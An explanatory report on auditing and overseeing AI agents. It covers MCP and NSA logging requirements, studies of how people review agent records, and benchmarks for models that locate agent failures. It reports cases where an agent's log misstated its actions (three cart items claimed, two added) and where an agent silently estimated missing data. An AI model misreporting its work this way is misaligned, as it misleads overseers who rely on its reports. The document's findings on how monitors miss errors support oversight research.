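For security, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean up outputs. It recommends logging but doesn't require it, and puts it in a separate list of things that clients "should" do.

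| Part of an audit record | In the July 2026 specification | Left to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | Required in every call, and in a header for calls over the web | Storing it |
| Arguments | Part of the call; a server can have chosen ones copied into headers | Storing them and removing secrets |
| Who acted | Client programs should give their name and version | Linking the call to a person and a session |
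| Result | Returned to the client | Keeping a copy |
| Links between log entries | A standard place for tracing labels | Creating and storing the labels |
| The log itself | Recommended for clients | Its format, how long to keep it and who can edit it |

A new option lets a server mark arguments to be copied into headers. If the server for a database tool marks the `region` argument, for example, a gateway can filter calls by region as well as by tool name. Headers are visible to every system the request passes through, so the specification advises against using them for passwords or personal data.

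According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July revision also deprecated the protocol's Logging feature, and new software should use OpenTelemetry or an ordinary error stream instead. Logging let a server send messages to the client but did not provide an audit trail, and the server may now send those messages only if the client asks for them in the request being handled. Earlier in the year, the maintainers' 2026 roadmap had listed audit trails among the problems that companies run into, and they expected most of the solutions to be extensions outside the core specification.

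In its May 2026 security guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) says that many MCP implementations keep no log or record only minimal operational data, though it gives no count. It recommends logging every tool and model call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result. A reviewer can use the hash, a short code calculated from the result, to check whether a stored result has changed since the call. The reviewer can't reconstruct the result from the hash, so reading it also requires a copy.

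The NSA also wants logs to show a traceable sequence of actions across sessions. MCP has had no built-in sessions since July, so developers need another identifier to group an agent's calls. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent, its version and the conversation. OpenTelemetry suggests that production systems store prompts and outputs separately, with their own access controls, and put only a reference in the log. Its conventions for agents are still in development, so the fields may change.

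Many companies leave logging to a gateway. Obot, which sells a gateway, describes audit logging as a gateway's job in *MCP Is Just Getting Started*. A gateway can keep the same kind of log for every server behind it, but it misses anything the agent does in a shell with its own credentials.

Tool design also affects how useful the log is. If a log records only tool names, an entry for `create_pull_request` still shows what the agent did, but an entry for a general tool such as `execute_sql` looks the same whether the agent read a table or deleted it. The `api_call` tool that did well in ServiceNow's experiment has the same weakness, so its log needs to include the arguments. MCP makes a good audit log easier to build, but scaffolding that saves every shell command with its time, folder and output could easily provide better records than an MCP server that logs nothing.

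### How well people find mistakes

A complete record doesn't help if the reviewer can't find the mistake in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that browses the web, runs code and edits files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents. Eight people took part in both the first and second studies.

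In the first study, participants ran the agent on three tasks at once. The display listed each step, with summaries and screenshots. Among the attempts that finished, 1 of 9 pizza orders was wrong, as were 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 calculations of how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart had only two. The participant read the log and believed it.

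The second study tested three shorter displays of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" display gave a short text with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement met. Participants could always open the full list of steps. They had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct, and for some tasks "insufficient information" also counted as a right judgement. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

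| Display | Right judgements of wrong answers | Right judgements of correct answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

Each display had its own tasks, so some of the difference may come from task difficulty. The participants' comments suggest another reason, since people who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart, for example, can show that the agent opened the right website without showing that it misread the price there.

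For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added a specification to the full list of steps and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight answers, half of which were wrong, using this display for four and the list of steps alone for the other four.

| | Steps only | Steps and specification |
|---|---|---|
| Right judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
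| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper's averages imply the second row, but it isn't a published figure. With either display, participants missed almost half of the wrong answers. The two extra right judgements came from correct answers that participants had rejected when they saw only the steps.

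Participants caught errors about 15 percent faster with the specification, although with so few people this could be chance. The rise in confidence among those who accepted a wrong answer is slightly better supported, but its margin of error nearly includes zero.

The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence, but they didn't test the display without them. A list of ticks is quick to read, even when some are wrong. The researchers made the specifications by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

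The result might be different in ordinary work. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make this effort in everyday life. The later two studies also covered only questions with a right or wrong answer, not actions such as deleting a file.

### File names in Claude Code's display

In February 2026, Claude Code users argued with Anthropic about how much detail the tool should display. Version 2.1.20 had replaced the names of files the agent read with lines such as "Read 3 files", and search terms with "Searched for 1 pattern", according to *Claude Code Update Removes File Path Visibility, Sparking User Backlash* by WXLCKNO. Users asked for the names back, or at least for a setting to show them.

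One Hacker News user wrote that they had often been able to tell from the file names when to interrupt the agent and give it more context, which saved thousands of tokens. Another worked on code with several hundred library projects and needed to know if the agent had started in the wrong one, which a message like "Read 3 files" doesn't show.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied there, as bcherny, that Anthropic wanted defaults that suit most users, with options for everyone else. The team changed the existing verbose mode so that it showed file paths but no longer showed the model's full reasoning. In another thread with Cherny, a user objected that the new mode differed from the old default and that people who wanted a truly verbose mode had lost it.

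Anthropic also hid the model's reasoning by default. Cherny said that most people don't look at it and that leaving out the summaries makes responses faster. Users can turn the summaries back on.

Neither side published data on how often the file names helped someone catch a mistake. The names were still available in verbose mode, so the change mainly affected people who were watching the agent work and could have stopped it early. A file name is much shorter than the reasoning and screenshots that overwhelmed Magentic-UI's users, so cutting it saves readers little time and removes a fact they can check for themselves.

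### How well models find mistakes

A model could first search a long record and point the reviewer to the likely mistake. Researchers call this failure attribution. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) defines it as finding the decisive step that introduced the failure. The table shows some benchmarks for this task, with sizes from *CatchBench* (2026), *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) and *SearchAuditor* (2026).

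| Benchmark | Records | Source of the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIL (2025) | 148 runs with 841 errors | People marked the errors |
| Who&When (2025) | 184 failed runs | People marked the decisive step |
| Who&When Pro (2026) | 12,326 failed runs | Researchers inserted an error |
| SearchAuditBench (2026) | 1,243 failed web searches | Experts marked the errors |

Early results were poor. When Deshpande and colleagues introduced TRAIL in 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 percent. In the original tests on Who&When, which covers teams of agents, the best method correctly identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of runs but the exact step in only 14.2 percent.

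*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compared GPT-4o with simple guesses at which step contained the error in 143 of TRAIL's records, which averaged about 32 steps. GPT-4o never named the exact step, while always choosing the middle step was right in 10 percent of the research tasks and 3 percent of the programming tasks. GPT-4o came within two steps of the error in 18 percent of the records, but a random guess in a 32-step record would do so about 16 percent of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do much better.

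Longer records are probably harder to search. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found that when agents spend a long time gathering information, the decisive error tends to come later and the evidence for it is spread over more of the record. The first mistake isn't always the decisive one, because the agent may have repaired it. Methods that work on one benchmark can fail on another. In *Structural Baselines*, the text-based method that came closest to beating simple guesses on Who&When did 7.7 points worse than such guesses on TRAIL. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of length, since the tasks and the kinds of error also differ.

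How the record is presented to the model also seems to matter. According to *FALAT* (2026), a model that reads the whole record as one long text is sensitive to where the evidence appears and in what order. FALAT instead organises the steps into a hierarchy and tracks the dependencies between them. It located errors in Who&When more accurately than earlier methods with all three models tested. A log that links each call to the one that caused it could make this kind of search easier, though the experiment didn't test such logs.

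The correct answers in these benchmarks are uncertain because people can disagree about which step was decisive. Who&When Pro avoids this problem by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping only the runs that then fail (*ReCast*, 2026). The cause is therefore known, but an inserted error may be easier or harder to find than one an agent makes itself.

A model that reads only the transcript also can't find what the transcript lacks, such as data that stayed inside a program. A tool's wording can mislead it, as it misled the checkers that accepted 20 documents as the archive's total. For many tasks, a reviewer can first check the outcome without searching the record. A short program can query GitHub to find out whether the pull request exists, which branch it came from and which files it changed, then compare the results with the user's request.
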